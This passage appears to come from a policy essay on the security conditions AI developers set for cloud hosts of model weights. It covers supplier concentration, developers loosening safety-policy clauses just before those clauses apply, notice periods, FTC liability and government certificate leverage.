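The cloud market is already concentrated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to its main cloud suppliers. At least $389.9 billion of that, or about 82%, goes to Amazon, Google's parent company, SpaceX and Microsoft, all of which build rival models. The remaining suppliers include the smaller clouds Nscale and Lambda. If a condition drove those smaller firms out, Anthropic would depend even more on its competitors.

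Concentrating models at fewer hosts has some security benefits. Fewer sites means fewer copies of the weights, and tests by SemiAnalysis found serious faults at several smaller clouds. But each remaining host would have more power to delay a release, and a single flaw in its systems would expose more models.

The wording of a developer's condition affects which hosts stay in business. A certificate requirement favours the large clouds, while the model clause favours any host willing to be inspected. If developers paid the assessor from a common fund, small hosts would pay only to fix the problems the assessor finds.

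A developer can end its dependence on outside hosts by building its own data centres, as Anthropic has begun to do. If the condition covered only third parties, the developer could also avoid inspection by moving to its own sites. The model clause therefore covers those sites too.

### Rewriting a clause before it applies

Making a promise is much easier for a developer than keeping it, so the developer is most tempted to change the promise just before it would constrain it. Most of the documented examples of such changes are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic explains its changes in public.

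In one case, Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in May 2025, eight days before it released the first model under that standard. The February 2026 rewrite is a less clear-cut case. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy had a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It also dropped security at roughly RAND's SL4 from its own future commitments and instead recommended it for the industry. Eight and a half months later, it told investors that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

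Anthropic had loosened an escape clause earlier. Its first policy allowed weaker protections in response to a competitor's behaviour only in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed them if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

An honest company's corrections would also cluster just before deadlines, because people examine a rule most closely, and so find its mistakes, when they are about to apply it. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, kept its existing protections through the February rewrite, and added Risk Reports and public security goals. Williams and Freund largely agree with Anthropic's justification for the rewrite.

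The timing of the changes alone cannot show which explanation is right, but their direction gives some evidence, because honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, two in a row would both loosen it a quarter of the time, so two cases are weak grounds for suspicion. Critics also notice loosened rules more than tightened ones.

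A notice period would help in either case. If the six months' notice in the model clause had applied to the insider exclusion, Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter standard until November 2025, delay Claude Opus 4, or admit that it was breaking its policy. The drawback is that an honest correction would have to wait just as long, even if the old wording is badly wrong. Removing the notice rule would also have to require notice, or the developer could delete the rule first.

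### What liability does to promises

A developer could face legal action for making a false promise about a host's security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that its hosts used certain controls when they did not, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive, even though another company had failed to run the controls.

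The FTC is already looking at related claims by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its investigation began in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands sent to each company run to 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not accused either company of lying about a host.

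Liability could make a developer check its claims or stop making them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its statement about a host is false, and a false statement would cost it $100 million. On average, making the statement would cost it $10 million. If an assessor can check the statement for $5 million, the developer should pay for the check. If the host doesn't admit assessors, the developer's cheapest option is to replace the statement with a vague promise of "appropriate" security. Legal pressure is therefore more likely to produce honest promises where developers have audit rights.

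The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering shows how a company writes about danger when it may be sued over what it says. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. The section mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus discusses existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that it neglects risks to anyone other than investors. Liability seems to have led Anthropic to include many more warnings, without necessarily making them clearer.

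Safety frameworks may not follow the same pattern, because the legal pressures differ. A company selling shares can face legal trouble for omitting a risk, so it has a reason to list everything. A company that publishes a framework is more likely to face trouble for a specific claim that turns out to be false than for an omission, which gives it a reason to write less. California's law adds to that pressure by penalising large developers that break their own frameworks, although it also requires those frameworks to cover certain subjects.

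A deployment condition lets a developer promise not to send weights to a host that lacks a current report from a named assessor. This promise is specific, and it is safer than promising that the host is secure because the developer controls whether it keeps it. Outsiders can also check the date on the report.

### Government certificates as leverage

If a condition accepts only a FedRAMP certificate, US officials gain some control over where a developer can run its models. They could delay or withdraw a host's authorisation, and the developer's own framework would then stop the deployment. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) already described the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its share offering.

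The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gives this worry a basis in fact. According to The Next Web, the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

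The Pentagon's action concerned Anthropic's own products and did not involve FedRAMP or a host. It is evidence that officials may apply a security label to a developer during a dispute over their use of its models, but not that they would misuse a cloud certificate. Withdrawing a certificate from Amazon or Google would also disrupt the many agencies that use their services. Officials could target a single developer more precisely through a smaller host, or through a site that a large host had built mainly for that developer.

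A developer can limit this leverage by not requiring any government certificate. Under the model clause, a certificate only spares the assessor from inspecting the controls it covers. If officials withdrew it, the assessor would have to inspect those controls, but the host could still pass.
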